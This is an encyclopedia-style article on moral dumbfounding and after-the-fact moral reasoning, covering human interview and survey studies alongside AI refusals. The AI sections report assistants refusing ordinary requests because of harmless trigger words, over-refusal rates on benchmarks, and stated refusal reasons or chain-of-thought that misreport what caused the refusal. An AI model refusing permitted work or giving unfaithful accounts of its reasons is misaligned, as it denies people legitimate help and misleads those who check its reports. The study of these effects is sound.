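# Moral dumbfounding, after-the-fact moral reasoning and the reasons AI systems give for objecting

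## Causes, stated reasons and justifications

In moral psychology, moral dumbfounding occurs when a person keeps a moral judgment, stubbornly and with puzzlement, without reasons that support it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues introduced the term around 2000, using stories such as one about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, in secret and with two forms of contraception. Most people who hear the story condemn the pair at once and only then start looking for reasons. Dumbfounding casts doubt on what people ordinarily assume when they argue about morality, that the reasons people give have something to do with the judgments they reach.

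AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes refuse a request on moral grounds and state why. An AI objection is a refusal or protest of this kind, together with its stated reasons. As with people, the stated reasons do not always match what produced the refusal.

### Three questions about one objection

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to draft a dismissal letter. The request gives the employee's name, his job title and the dates of eleven late arrivals, and it calls him a leech. The assistant declines, saying the letter would compromise the employee's privacy. The manager replaces "leech" with "employee", changes nothing else and resends the request, and the assistant writes the letter. Because these systems vary from run to run, the manager tries each version ten times and gets the same results. The hostile word triggered the refusal. Privacy can't have triggered it, because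 both versions contained the same private facts.

Suppose a man hears that a neighbour, alone in her house, cut up an old national flag and cleaned her bathroom with it. He says it was wrong because of what it did to the veterans who had to watch, but in the story he heard, no veteran saw it. His reason is harm-based, meaning that it appeals to damage the act did, will do or could have done, but the damage he cites did not happen. Suppose also that a flash of disgust at the image set off his condemnation.

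An objection by a person or an AI system raises three questions: what caused it, what the objector says caused it, and what would justify it. A stated reason is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the judgment or refusal. A justifying reason is one that would make the objection right, whether or not that reason produced it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a closely related distinction in the philosophy of action, between the reasons that favour an action, those that motivate it and those that explain it. It gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she acts because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she tells Parliament that she did it for the children, she cites a reason that justifies the tax but played no part in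 her decision. Othello, by contrast, kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, and he would say so. His belief is false, and infidelity would not justify murder anyway, so nothing favours what he does, but his stated reason is faithful because it is the one that moved him. If the man with the flag story had misheard it and been moved by a real belief that veterans were watching, his stated reason would also be false but faithful.

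The dismissal letter can illustrate every way the answers agree or differ. The assistant refuses in each row below, and only the surrounding facts change.

| What triggered the refusal | What the assistant cites | What would justify refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records pasted into the request | The medical records | The medical records | Faithful and justifying |
| The employee's name | The employee's name | Nothing: a dismissal letter has to name someone | Faithful, but no justification |
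| The word "leech" | Medical records, which the request does contain | The medical records | Justifying, but unfaithful |
| A line showing that the employee had reported a safety breach | His privacy | The dismissal punishes him for that report | Good cause, misreported |
| The word "leech" | His privacy | The dismissal punishes him for reporting a safety breach | All three differ |
| The word "leech" | His privacy | Nothing | The original example |

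The third row is awkward in practice because someone who checks only whether the cited reason is a good one will pass it, and will then be surprised when the assistant helps a politer manager circulate the same medical records. Both people and machines can have a good reason available without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with two reasons to hoover early, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They may recognise both reasons but act on only one. Donald Davidson used this point in 1963 to argue that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do.

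The Chancellor is lying, whereas the man with the flag story is confabulating, which means giving a sincere but false account of why one judged or acted as one did. Confabulation is much harder to catch than lying because the speaker has nothing to hide.

### Rationalism and intuitionism

What usually causes a moral judgment? Rationalists answer that reasoning does: a person considers who got hurt, what rights were at stake and so on, and arrives at a verdict. Intuitionists answer that a fast verdict comes first and that most of the reasoning follows it. (In philosophy "intuitionism" also names a doctrine about self-evident moral truths, which is a separate matter.)

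The best-known rationalist in psychology is Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the study of moral judgment in the 1970s and 1980s. He gave people dilemmas, most famously one about a man named Heinz who must decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. *Theories of Development* (Crain, 1985) explains that Kohlberg was interested mainly in the reasoning behind people's answers, not in whether they said yes or no. He sorted that reasoning into six stages of moral development. He described moral reasoning as "the conscious process of using ordinary moral language." His method depends on the assumption, noted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, that the people he interviewed were engaged in some form of reasoning. He took this for granted and set out to find what kind.

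Intuitionists usually trace their view to David Hume. In the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* headed *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, Hume wrote that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of," and that the feeling is commonly so gentle that people confuse it with an idea. This implies that people misreport their moral judgments as reasoned because they don't notice the feeling that moved them. Hume was not a simple intuitionist, though, since in his later *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* he suspected that "reason and sentiment concur in almost all moral determinations and conclusions."

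The modern version comes from Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. Haidt argued that most moral judgments are directly caused by moral intuitions, which are verdicts that appear in the mind without awareness of the steps behind them. Reasoning comes later, when somebody asks for a justification. In rationalist models, a person reasons briefly like a judge who condemns only if there is condemning evidence, but Haidt thought people reason more like a lawyer building a case for a client already chosen. He was describing how people judge, not how they should, and he offered the model as a plausible alternative to rationalism, not an established fact.

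It is hard to decide between the two views from interviews alone. Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb reported in 1991 that people who condemned acts such as abortion also tended to mention harmful consequences, while people who saw nothing wrong generally did not. They concluded that factual beliefs shape moral judgments, so someone who thinks life begins at conception will oppose abortion for that reason. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief about when life begins. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral psychologists now combine the two views. They hold that many everyday judgments are immediate, but that people can still reason their way to new ones when a case is hard or someone gives them an argument.

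### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first run enormous numbers of examples through a neural network, which adjusts the strength of its internal connections until it captures the patterns in the examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Developers then train the model further on chosen examples, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others.

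Refusing comes mostly from that later training. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. The model learns to refuse based on whatever predicts refusal in those pairs, which can include harmless wording as well as harmful intent. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The request contains "create a video" and "Can you help me", and training can tie those harmless phrases to refusal. To test this, they had another model remove the harmful part of the harmful requests used in training, so that stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became retrieving them legally. Before the training, an open model without safety restrictions refused under 4% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests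 alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, it still refused 71%.

Commercial assistants do far better than that laboratory model, but they still have the same problem. A stock example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is the question "How to kill a python process", which contains an alarming verb but is about stopping a computer program. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models consistently refuse 0.4 to 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an established test of this kind, and 15 to 45% in the newer FalseReject. It also reports that on one hard set of prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, a separate filter caused most of the refusals. The filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself wrote a refusal to another 6.2%.

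People can pick up arbitrary triggers too. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) describes a 2005 experiment by Wheatley and Haidt in which highly hypnotisable volunteers learned under hypnosis to feel disgust at a neutral word such as "often". They then rated the behaviour in various stories, and on average they judged it more harshly in some of the stories that contained the word, even though the word had no moral content. The effect didn't appear in every story, and it made judgments slightly harsher, whereas the leech example involves a flat refusal.

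Older AI models often refused without giving reasons. In the tests behind *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 144 bare refusals, 72% of them identical, saying roughly that it was sorry and couldn't assist. A bare refusal is the AI equivalent of an unsupported declaration, such as "it's just wrong", which restates the verdict instead of giving a reason. It can hardly misreport a cause because it doesn't state one. Newer models vary their refusals and give reasons, which is more useful to the person asking but means the reasons can be unfaithful.

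Training a model on reasons doesn't by itself make its refusals depend on them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on a stock refusal followed by a rationale with models trained on the rationale alone. In roughly 90% of the cases examined, the models trained with the stock refusal relied on cues that had less to do with the content of the request. The models trained on rationales alone responded to more meaningful parts of the request and refused fewer harmless requests.

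### Timing and truth

Many current models also write a chain-of-thought, the text a language model writes as working before its final answer. This seems to solve the problem of finding out why a model refused, because a refusal that follows the working should result from it.

A model that writes its reasons before its verdict may still have reached the verdict first. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined five small models on four yes-or-no tasks, one of which asked whether a piece of social behaviour was acceptable. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began its written reasoning and checked whether a simple statistical test could predict the final answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored above 0.99 on the social task for every model. The scores ran from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical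 deduction, where the written reasoning improved most models' answers. So these models had largely settled the social verdict before they wrote any reasoning. It is less clear how far this extends to models trained specifically to reason at length. The researchers could predict the answers of the one such model they tried to some extent, but they had little success in changing those answers by altering its internal activity.

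Cox and colleagues call reasoning post hoc when the model has determined its answer before the reasoning begins. This concerns timing and is easy to confuse with unfaithfulness, which concerns whether the stated reason is true. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test for unfaithful reasoning, combines the two by counting reasoning as post hoc only if it rationalises a predetermined answer and fails to reflect the actual decision process. Under that definition, post hoc reasoning can never be faithful. Lanham, Chen and colleagues had been more careful in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), where they wrote that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that avoiding it does not guarantee faithfulness, although reasoning that does shape the answer has fewer ways to be unfaithful.

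Whether a person identified a reason before or after making a judgment does not determine whether that reason caused it. Suppose a woman learns that her brother has read her diary and is furious before she has thought about it. Asked why, she says that the diary was private. She found this reason after she was already angry, but it is very likely correct, because the invasion of privacy set her off. A juror, by contrast, might deliberate for an hour, be persuaded by the evidence about motive, and later tell a friend that the fingerprints decided it. Her account is false, even though she had weighed the fingerprints before the verdict.

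There is some evidence that post hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning are distinct in models as well. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model's initial leaning towards an answer was weak. The model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, the usual sign of post hoc reasoning, mostly on questions where that leaning was strong. If the two properties were the same, they should have occurred on the same questions.

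The problem in the dismissal-letter case is that the word "leech" triggered the assistant's objection, but the assistant cited something else. It may also have produced its reason late, but that alone would not make the reason inaccurate. If the request had contained medical records that triggered an instant refusal, citing privacy afterward would have been accurate.

When an AI system's stated reasons for objecting are not what led it to object, it may be showing a fault that people share. The man in the flag example also condemned first and cited something that had not moved him. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) makes the comparison more generally, noting that human explanations may also leave out crucial steps, misdescribe the reasoning behind a decision, or aim at convincing others. Some results could suggest instead that the models' moral language has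 no moral judgment behind it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored 13 models on Kohlberg's stages of moral development and found that nearly all gave reasons from the top two stages, while most human adults are at the fourth. Some of the models paired those reasons with choices typical of a much lower stage. The strength of the human comparison depends on how often people really cite reasons that did not move them, and on whether the experiments that seem to show this hold up.

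## Moral dumbfounding and how it is measured

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) defined the phenomenon as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons." On this definition, a woman who says incest is wrong because God forbids it isn't dumbfounded, because she has a reason, whether or not it is a good one. A man who runs out of reasons and changes his mind isn't dumbfounded either.

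Later researchers have mostly dropped stubbornness and puzzlement from the definition. McHugh (2018), in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, pointed out that the words "stubborn" and "puzzled" appear only in the abstract of the original report. He argued that both follow from the rest of the definition. Anyone who keeps a judgment after an interviewer has shown that she has no reasons for it will look stubborn, and noticing the lack is likely to puzzle her. He acknowledged that these signs can help to separate people who can't find a reason from people who won't give one, which is otherwise hard to do, especially when a computer replaces the interviewer.

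### The original interviews

The idea grew out of an earlier project on how moral reasoning differs by age, social class and country. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told people in Brazil and the United States stories about acts that were offensive but harmless. In one, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a brother and sister kiss on the mouth. The story about cleaning a bathroom with the national flag also comes from this project. Asked why they condemned these acts, some people in both countries gave replies such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog." An unsupported declaration like this may be the only reason the person can give, or it may just be the first thing she says.

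To find out which, somebody has to keep asking. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy videotaped about thirty students at the University of Virginia while an interviewer played devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the student had said. Each student faced five tasks:

- **Heinz.** The researchers included Kohlberg's dilemma about the stolen drug as a comparison. Two people's interests conflict, so they expected it to set off ordinary reasoning.
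- **Incest.** The siblings Julie and Mark, on their summer break from college, are alone one night in a cabin by a French beach and decide that it would be fun to make love. She is on the pill and he wears a condom too. Both enjoy it. They decide never to repeat it, and the secret brings them closer.
- **Cannibal.** A woman who works in a medical school's pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a corpse that someone had left to the school for research.
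- **Roach.** The student may drink a glass of juice into which the experimenter has just dipped a sterilised cockroach.
- **Soul.** The student may earn two dollars by signing a paper that sells his or her soul, after death, to the experimenter. A note on the paper makes clear that the contract isn't binding.

The researchers expected Incest and Cannibal to produce an instant sense that the act was wrong. They removed the harm from both stories so that students couldn't use the harm-based reasons that people in Western cultures usually give. They used Roach and Soul, which have no moral content, to see whether people also refuse things, and stick to the refusal, without being able to say what the danger is.

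After each verdict or decision, the interviewer argued back. When students condemned the siblings, the interviewer mainly argued that nobody had been harmed and that an act isn't wrong just because it's disgusting. The student then filled in a short questionnaire about how confident, confused and irritated they felt, and how much the judgment rested on reasoning or on gut feeling.

The researchers went through the tapes and counted unsupported declarations, arguments that students started and then dropped, dead ends where students gave up, and the number of times they said "I don't know." They timed how long students took to produce a first argument, and also recorded ums, laughter, doubtful expressions, face touching and fiddling with a pen. They considered the clearest evidence of dumbfounding to be a student's admission that he or she thought the act was wrong but couldn't explain why.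 Two students made one such admission each about Heinz, while 11 students made 24 about Cannibal, 13 made 22 about Soul, and 23 made 38 about Incest.

Twenty-three students out of about thirty is a high count, and it is the closest the report comes to a rate of dumbfounding. But it counts remarks made at any point in an interview, so it would include a student who said "I can't explain it" and then thought of a reason a minute later, or one who ended up deciding that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. The report has no figure for how many students were still condemning the act without reasons when the interview ended.

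The comparison with Heinz also has a problem, because students mostly approved of Heinz and mostly condemned the siblings and the cannibal. The researchers were therefore comparing approval with condemnation as well as one kind of story with another, and people might find it harder to explain why something is wrong than why it is all right.

Lund University's psychology department issued the study as a 29-page report in 2000, and it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Most researchers cite a manuscript version that puts Haidt's name first. For almost two decades, nearly all the direct evidence for moral dumbfounding came from the study's thirty or so participants. Theorists built a good deal on that evidence, including the intuitionist model that Haidt published in 2001.

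### Persistence is not dumbfounding

At the start of the study, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. These figures are often cited. In a sample this small, the difference is a net change of three or four people. Royzman, Kim and Leeman argue in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that participants did have reasons. They subtracted the 32% from 100% to get "a moral dumbfounding estimate of 68%." Björklund and his co-authors gave no such estimate themselves.

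The 68% measures persistence. It covers everyone who, by the end, still had not accepted the siblings' behavior, including any students who had given a good reason or had not believed that the night would be harmless. Some of the 68% were probably dumbfounded, but subtracting the students who accepted the behavior doesn't show how many.

The error can be very large. When McHugh's team later ran similar interviews in Ireland, they added a story in which a man called Paul pushes a large stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Eight of the 31 participants ended up saying that Paul had done nothing wrong. The same subtraction would count the other 23 (74%) as dumbfounded, but 20 of them gave reasons for condemning Paul, and only three ran out of reasons.

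### Running the interviews again

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) looked for a measure that others could use. Their first study stayed close to the original. They interviewed 31 students and graduates in Limerick, Ireland, about the Heinz, Incest, Cannibal and bridge stories, but left out the cockroach and soul tasks.

They changed Heinz so that everyone would be defending a condemnation. They added a line in which the druggist has Heinz arrested, then asked participants about the druggist, whom most disliked. They also rewrote Cannibal, because the dead person in the original had donated the body for research, and people in the pilot interviews reasonably objected that eating it isn't research. The new version made the body available for the lab workers' general use.

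Participants counted as dumbfounded about a story if they admitted to having no reasons for their judgment, or if they fell back on an unsupported declaration and gave nothing better when the interviewer questioned it. One participant's answer combined an unsupported declaration with an admission of having no reasons: "It just seems wrong and I cannot explain why, I don't know."

The 17% admissions and 9% unsupported declarations in the published summary are shares of the 124 answers that 31 people gave about four stories, of which 21 were admissions and 11 were unsupported declarations. Of the 31 people, 22 were dumbfounded at least once. The results also varied widely by story. Eighteen people were dumbfounded by Incest, 11 by Cannibal, three by the bridge story and none by Heinz, so an average over all four is a poor guide to any one of them.

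The difference between the taboo stories and the others therefore remained after the Heinz dilemma was revised. This is probably the best evidence that the original researchers had found a real effect, although the new sample was no bigger than theirs. McHugh coded the videos himself, using a codebook he had developed with advice from others.

The tapes also gave some support for treating the admissions and the unsupported declarations as signs of the same state. Participants laughed and smiled more when they gave either kind of answer than when they gave reasons. Overall, they laughed 2.8 times a minute when dumbfounded and 1.2 times when giving reasons. When dumbfounded, they also smiled for about twice as much of the time and were silent for longer. The tapes showed no difference in hesitating, frowning or fidgeting, which one might have expected as signs of puzzlement.

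### The critical slide

Interviews are slow, and participants may say odd things because someone is arguing with them in person. So McHugh and colleagues moved the task onto a computer. Participants read a story, rated the act from wrong to right and clicked through a series of counterarguments. They then reached what the researchers called the critical slide, which contained another defense of the act, a question about how there could be anything wrong with it, and three possible answers. In the first version, participants could choose that there was nothing wrong with the act, that "Incest is just wrong" (or the equivalent for the other stories), or that the act was wrong and they could provide a valid reason. Anyone who chose the last answer had to type the reason on the next screen.

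Of the 72 students who took this version, 68 chose the unsupported declaration at least once. Even for the Heinz story, which had produced no dumbfounded answers in the interviews, 45 of them chose it. The researchers concluded that the measure was bad. Including "it's just wrong" in a list of answers makes it look respectable, and choosing it is a quick way to get to the next screen. When the researchers went back to the interviews, they found that 23 of the 31 participants had used an unsupported declaration and then given reasons for at least one of their judgments. The phrase is often only the start of an answer, so researchers should ask a further question before counting it as dumbfounding.

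In the second version they replaced the declaration with an admission, "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." They gave this version to another 72 students and then to 101 people recruited online and paid 70 cents each. The admission made up 20% of the students' answers and 16% of the online group's. Some people chose "I can provide a valid reason" and then typed either an unsupported declaration or something like "They are related," which only describes the act. When the researchers counted these replies as dumbfounded too, the figures rose to 32% and 24%.

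| Setting | What counted as dumbfounded | Share of all answers | People dumbfounded at least once | Julie and Mark story only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, 31 people | Admission, or unsupported declaration with nothing better to follow | 26% | 71% | 58% |
| First slide, 72 students | Choosing "just wrong" | 66% | 94% | 75% |
| Second slide, 72 students | Choosing "can't think of a reason" | 20% | 56% | 25% |
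| Second slide, same students | The same, or typing an empty reason | 32% | 79% | 43% |
| Second slide, 101 people online | Choosing "can't think of a reason" | 16% | 44% | 16% |
| Second slide, same people online | The same, or typing an empty reason | 24% | 56% | 28% |

Someone could truthfully cite the same set of studies to argue that moral dumbfounding is rare (16%) or common (94%). Much of the spread comes from the wording on the slide and from whether the rate counts answers or people. Counting people gives a higher rate because a person who responds to four stories has four chances to be dumbfounded at least once.

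An interviewer can reject a weak reason and ask for another, whereas the computer accepts anything a participant types, so an interview should expose more people who can't support their first answer. But it also puts more pressure on people to give up reasons they still believe, which is a large part of what critics object to.

Another reason to be careful with the percentages is that people who think Julie and Mark did nothing wrong can't be dumbfounded about them. It makes sense to leave those people out and ask what share of those still condemning the pair had no reason to give. In the interviews, it was 18 out of 20 (90%). On the second slide, counting only people who admitted having no reason, it was 18 out of 60 students (30%) and 16 out of 70 people online (23%).

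The difference between stories was also much smaller in the computer versions. In the interviews, Incest and Cannibal accounted for 29 of the 32 dumbfounded answers. On the second slide, students chose the admission 32 times for those two stories and 27 times for Heinz and the bridge, a difference that could easily be chance. The online group showed a clear difference, 58 against 38, but only after the researchers added the typed replies. This is awkward because the original design was meant to show that harmless taboo acts leave people short of reasons in a way that Heinz doesn't.

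*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of course notes, questions whether the computer studies worked and suggests that participants may have been rushing. The slide does make rushing tempting, because participants who choose "can't think of a reason" don't have to type one. But if they had been learning to save effort, they should have chosen it more often as the stories went on. The students showed no such trend, and among online participants the choice peaked at the third story and then fell. This makes growing boredom unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that some participants were careless from the start.

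### Samples from outside the West

All of this work had used Western participants. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed the second version of the slide to 165 students in China, 181 people of Indian nationality and 264 people in a mixed sample, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. This time they counted only the admissions, to avoid a dispute with critics who had argued that "because it's incest" might be a norm-based reason, meaning one that appeals to a rule the act breaks whether or not it harms anyone.

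Only 42 of the Chinese students saw all four stories, and half of them chose the admission at least once. The other 123 saw only Cannibal, and 38% of them chose the admission. In the Indian sample, 49% chose it at least once. For the mixed sample, the researchers replaced Incest and Cannibal because they thought those stories might offend. They used the story of the family that eats its dog and one about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. They also removed 11 people who came from Western countries or gave no country. Of the remaining 253, 39% chose the admission at least once, though many hadn't finished all four stories and so had fewer chances to choose it.

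For single stories, the rates ranged from 9% for the broken promise to 38% for Cannibal among the 123 Chinese students. The researchers tested whether each rate was above zero, and all of them were. This is a weak test because the slide offered three answers. If a third of the participants had clicked at random, about 11% of the whole sample would have chosen the admission without being dumbfounded.

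Random clicking can't be the whole explanation, because people's choices depended on the story. The Indian participants chose the admission 47 times for the bridge story and only 20 times for Heinz. The bridge story produced the highest rate in both the Indian and the mixed samples, which is strange because a man dies in it, giving people an obvious harm-based reason to condemn Paul. McHugh and colleagues consider whether some people choose the admission because they lack confidence in the reasons they have. They think this is unlikely on the whole, partly because people seem to dislike admitting that they have no reason. But it seems to fit someone who thinks that killing a man is wrong, has just read several times that it saved five lives, and no longer knows what to reply.

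For the Julie and Mark story, 17% of the Chinese students and 18% of the Indian participants chose the admission. In the Chinese group of 42, that was one person fewer than for Heinz. Many participants in both countries had said that the siblings did nothing wrong. Among those who condemned them, 30% in each country chose the admission, the same share as among the Irish students.

That agreement is some reason to think that the slide measures a fairly stable tendency, whatever that tendency is. But the samples were less varied than the list of countries suggests, because the researchers recruited through universities or among graduates, and the Indian and mixed samples took the survey in English.

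### Thinking about something else at the same time

If people judge first and then search for reasons, cognitive load (the extra mental work of thinking about something else) should interfere with the search but not the judgment. Haidt and Björklund wrote in 2008 that they had tested this in a second dumbfounding experiment, which they left out of the 2000 report. They said the load made students more dumbfounded but changed neither their judgments nor how easily the interviewer could persuade them.

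McHugh tested the effect of cognitive load in four experiments for his thesis. He counted them among seven attempts to make dumbfounding more or less common, and judged the evidence from the seven to be weak. He and three co-authors then ran a much larger test, with 1,686 people, published as *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023). Their prediction, registered in advance, was that people under load would give fewer reasons and would either be dumbfounded or change their minds. People under load did give fewer reasons and were dumbfounded more often, but they didn't change their judgments.

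This result would be expected if people don't need reasons to hold the judgment. It would also be expected if they had good reasons but found them harder to put into words while distracted. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because in both cases people would keep the same judgment but have more trouble explaining it.

For Julie and Mark, the most famous story, the researchers in the larger study found no good evidence either that load had an effect or that it had none, according to the notes in *Moral Dumbfounding*. They suggested that they may have had too few participants on that story to detect an effect.

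## Whether dumbfounded people really lack reasons

In every dumbfounding study, as in the cognitive load experiments, it is hard to distinguish people who have no reasons from people who can't put their reasons into words. Critics think most of the people who seemed dumbfounded did have reasons.

Whether the critics are right depends on what it takes to have a reason. A woman who condemns Julie and Mark may believe that the night will damage their relationship, which by her own standards counts against what they did. In that sense she has a reason, even if she never thinks of it during the interview. She may also endorse the reason when somebody shows it to her, state it without a prompt, or apply it consistently by condemning other acts that carry the same danger.

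Critics of dumbfounding usually count a person as having a reason if she endorses it when asked. Defenders require her to state it herself, and sometimes also to apply it consistently. They argue that a reason she merely agrees with may not have influenced her judgment. Much of the dispute is about which standard to use, because the same participants can count as dumbfounded under one and not under another.

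Royzman and colleagues use an example about a can of tuna to show what real dumbfounding would look like. Cassie eats only dolphin-safe tuna and refuses a can from her officemate Bernie because it has no label. Bernie explains that the can contains skipjack, which dolphins don't swim with. If Cassie believes him, has no other objection and still refuses because it "just doesn't feel right", she is dumbfounded. She isn't dumbfounded if she doubts his research or has a private rule against taking gifts from officemates. So researchers have to find out what people believe and which standards they hold before calling them dumbfounded.

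### Disbelieving the story

Royzman and colleagues first gave 24 undergraduates the Julie and Mark story and asked them to rate how believable four outcomes were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They doubted that the pair would never do it again (37), that the relationship would not suffer (25) and that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them (20). Every student rated at least one outcome at 40 or below.

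Strictly speaking, the story doesn't establish the last two. It ends with Julie and Mark feeling closer because of their secret, which doesn't rule out trouble in the family years later. The researchers also didn't ask these students whether the siblings had done wrong, so the students weren't defending a verdict they had just given, though most had probably formed one.

Telling people that no harm occurred may not settle whether they lack reasons, because people are bad at setting aside what they already believe. Royzman and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, who gave people made-up cases suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The experimenters then told the participants that this evidence was worthless, but they went on judging much as if it were sound.

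### Giving up reasons to be cooperative

In their second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 undergraduates one at a time, and 21 said what the siblings did was not OK. These students chose from a printed list of five reasons, all based on harm, and could add their own. A sixth option was for people who had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong.

The interviewer then recited a speech about consent, contraception and privacy, ending with the claim that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur." Only 19 of the 21 students heard it, because two had already picked the sixth option. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 declared at some point that they had no strong reason. Students also frowned and made remarks such as "This is confusing." By the standards of the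 original study, this successfully demonstrated dumbfounding.

Then the interviewer asked what they believed. All 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences, and 19 couldn't believe the relationship would be unaffected. Seventeen had dropped all their harm-based reasons or declared that they had no strong reason, while still expecting harm. When the interviewer pointed this out, all 17 agreed they shouldn't have dropped those reasons. Six couldn't explain why they had done so. Most of the others said they had felt pressured or had thought they had to answer as if harm were impossible.

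The researchers explain this by how conversation works. When a friend asks where you would travel if money were no object, replying that you can't afford a holiday misses the point. In the same way, a student who hears that the absence of harm is "a given" takes it as an instruction to leave harm out. If she keeps raising it, she contradicts the person in charge and may look slow or rude. Without it, she may have no reason she expects the interviewer to accept, so she says she has none, which Royzman and colleagues compare to a false confession.

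Under pressure, students even gave up reasons that the speech hadn't addressed. Seventeen students had said that the act could have done harm or that it broke a moral rule. Neither reason depends on harm having occurred, yet 15 of the 17 dropped at least one such reason. Seven of the ten students who had volunteered a norm-based reason later said they had no strong reason, although the interviewer had said nothing about whether incest breaks a rule.

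This is good evidence that people in a dumbfounding interview say they have no reasons when they do have some, but weaker evidence that those reasons explain their verdicts. The students saw the harm-based reasons on a printed list, so their answers show which reasons they would endorse, not which they would have thought of themselves. It was also very easy to count as having a reason on the question about bad consequences. Five of the seven students who thought the siblings' behavior was OK still couldn't believe that it would have no bad consequences. People can expect something to end badly and still think it isn't wrong. The question about the relationship better separated these seven from the students who condemned the behavior, since only one of the seven expected the relationship to be damaged.

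### From 53 people to one

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who condemn the siblings without any reason. They asked 53 undergraduates whether the act was OK, and 68% said it wasn't. Four weeks later the students chose between two statements, that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone or that it is wrong even if it harms nobody. They then read the story again and answered the two questions about the relationship and the consequences. The researchers waited four weeks partly to make students less likely to fit these answers to their earlier verdicts.

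Anyone who expected harm, or who thought that breaking a norm is wrong in itself, counted as having a reason. That left 14 of the 53 participants, ten of whom had said that the act was OK. An interviewer showed the other four their answers and pointed out the conflict if they didn't notice it. One woman withdrew her condemnation. Another decided that harmless acts can be wrong. A man explained that by "not OK" he had only meant that society disapproves. The other man admitted that his answers conflicted but didn't change them. The researchers therefore estimated that one person in 53 (1.9%) was dumbfounded, a rate not significantly greater than zero.

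McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), object to the final interviews. They argue that Royzman and colleagues blame social pressure for making people look dumbfounded, but then used social pressure to remove cases by confronting people with their inconsistencies and inviting them to revise their answers. Before the interviews, four of 53 people counted as dumbfounded, which is significantly more than zero. The objection is fair for the two women, but not for the man who had only been reporting what society thinks.

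The significance test settles little, because one real case is enough to show that dumbfounding exists, and 14 people are too few to show how common it is. The 53 students in the "one in 53" figure also include 17 who never condemned the siblings.

The third study also tested whether disgust drives the condemnation. Two weeks after the second survey, the students rated how far the story made them gag, feel nauseated or lose their appetite. Those ratings predicted condemnation on their own, but not once the researchers controlled for whether a student expected the relationship to suffer.

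### Risk and the drunk driver

Even people who believe the whole story can have a harm-based reason to condemn the siblings. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argued in *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012) that Julie and Mark were "reckless and licentious." He called the contraception a red herring, because the danger that matters is to their relationship. In another story, a lab worker eats part of a corpse, and Jacobson pointed out that people would be less willing to donate their bodies if they learned of it. He also thought that participants who seem dumbfounded have just given up arguing with an authority.

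Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, use an analogy to explain the point about recklessness. People condemn a drunk driver even if he gets home safely, because he could have killed someone. Telling them he hit nobody doesn't answer the objection. Julie and Mark also didn't know in advance that the night would turn out well, so "no harm was done" doesn't answer someone who thinks they took a bad risk.

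Stanley and colleagues tested whether people condemn an act more when they think it is riskier. They asked 238 people how wrong two acts were and how likely it was that each could have had harmful consequences. They made Julie and Mark first cousins to get a wider spread of ratings. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibal story, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In two further experiments, each with about 200 people, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 across six stories, including one about a hiker who has sex with a dead coyote.

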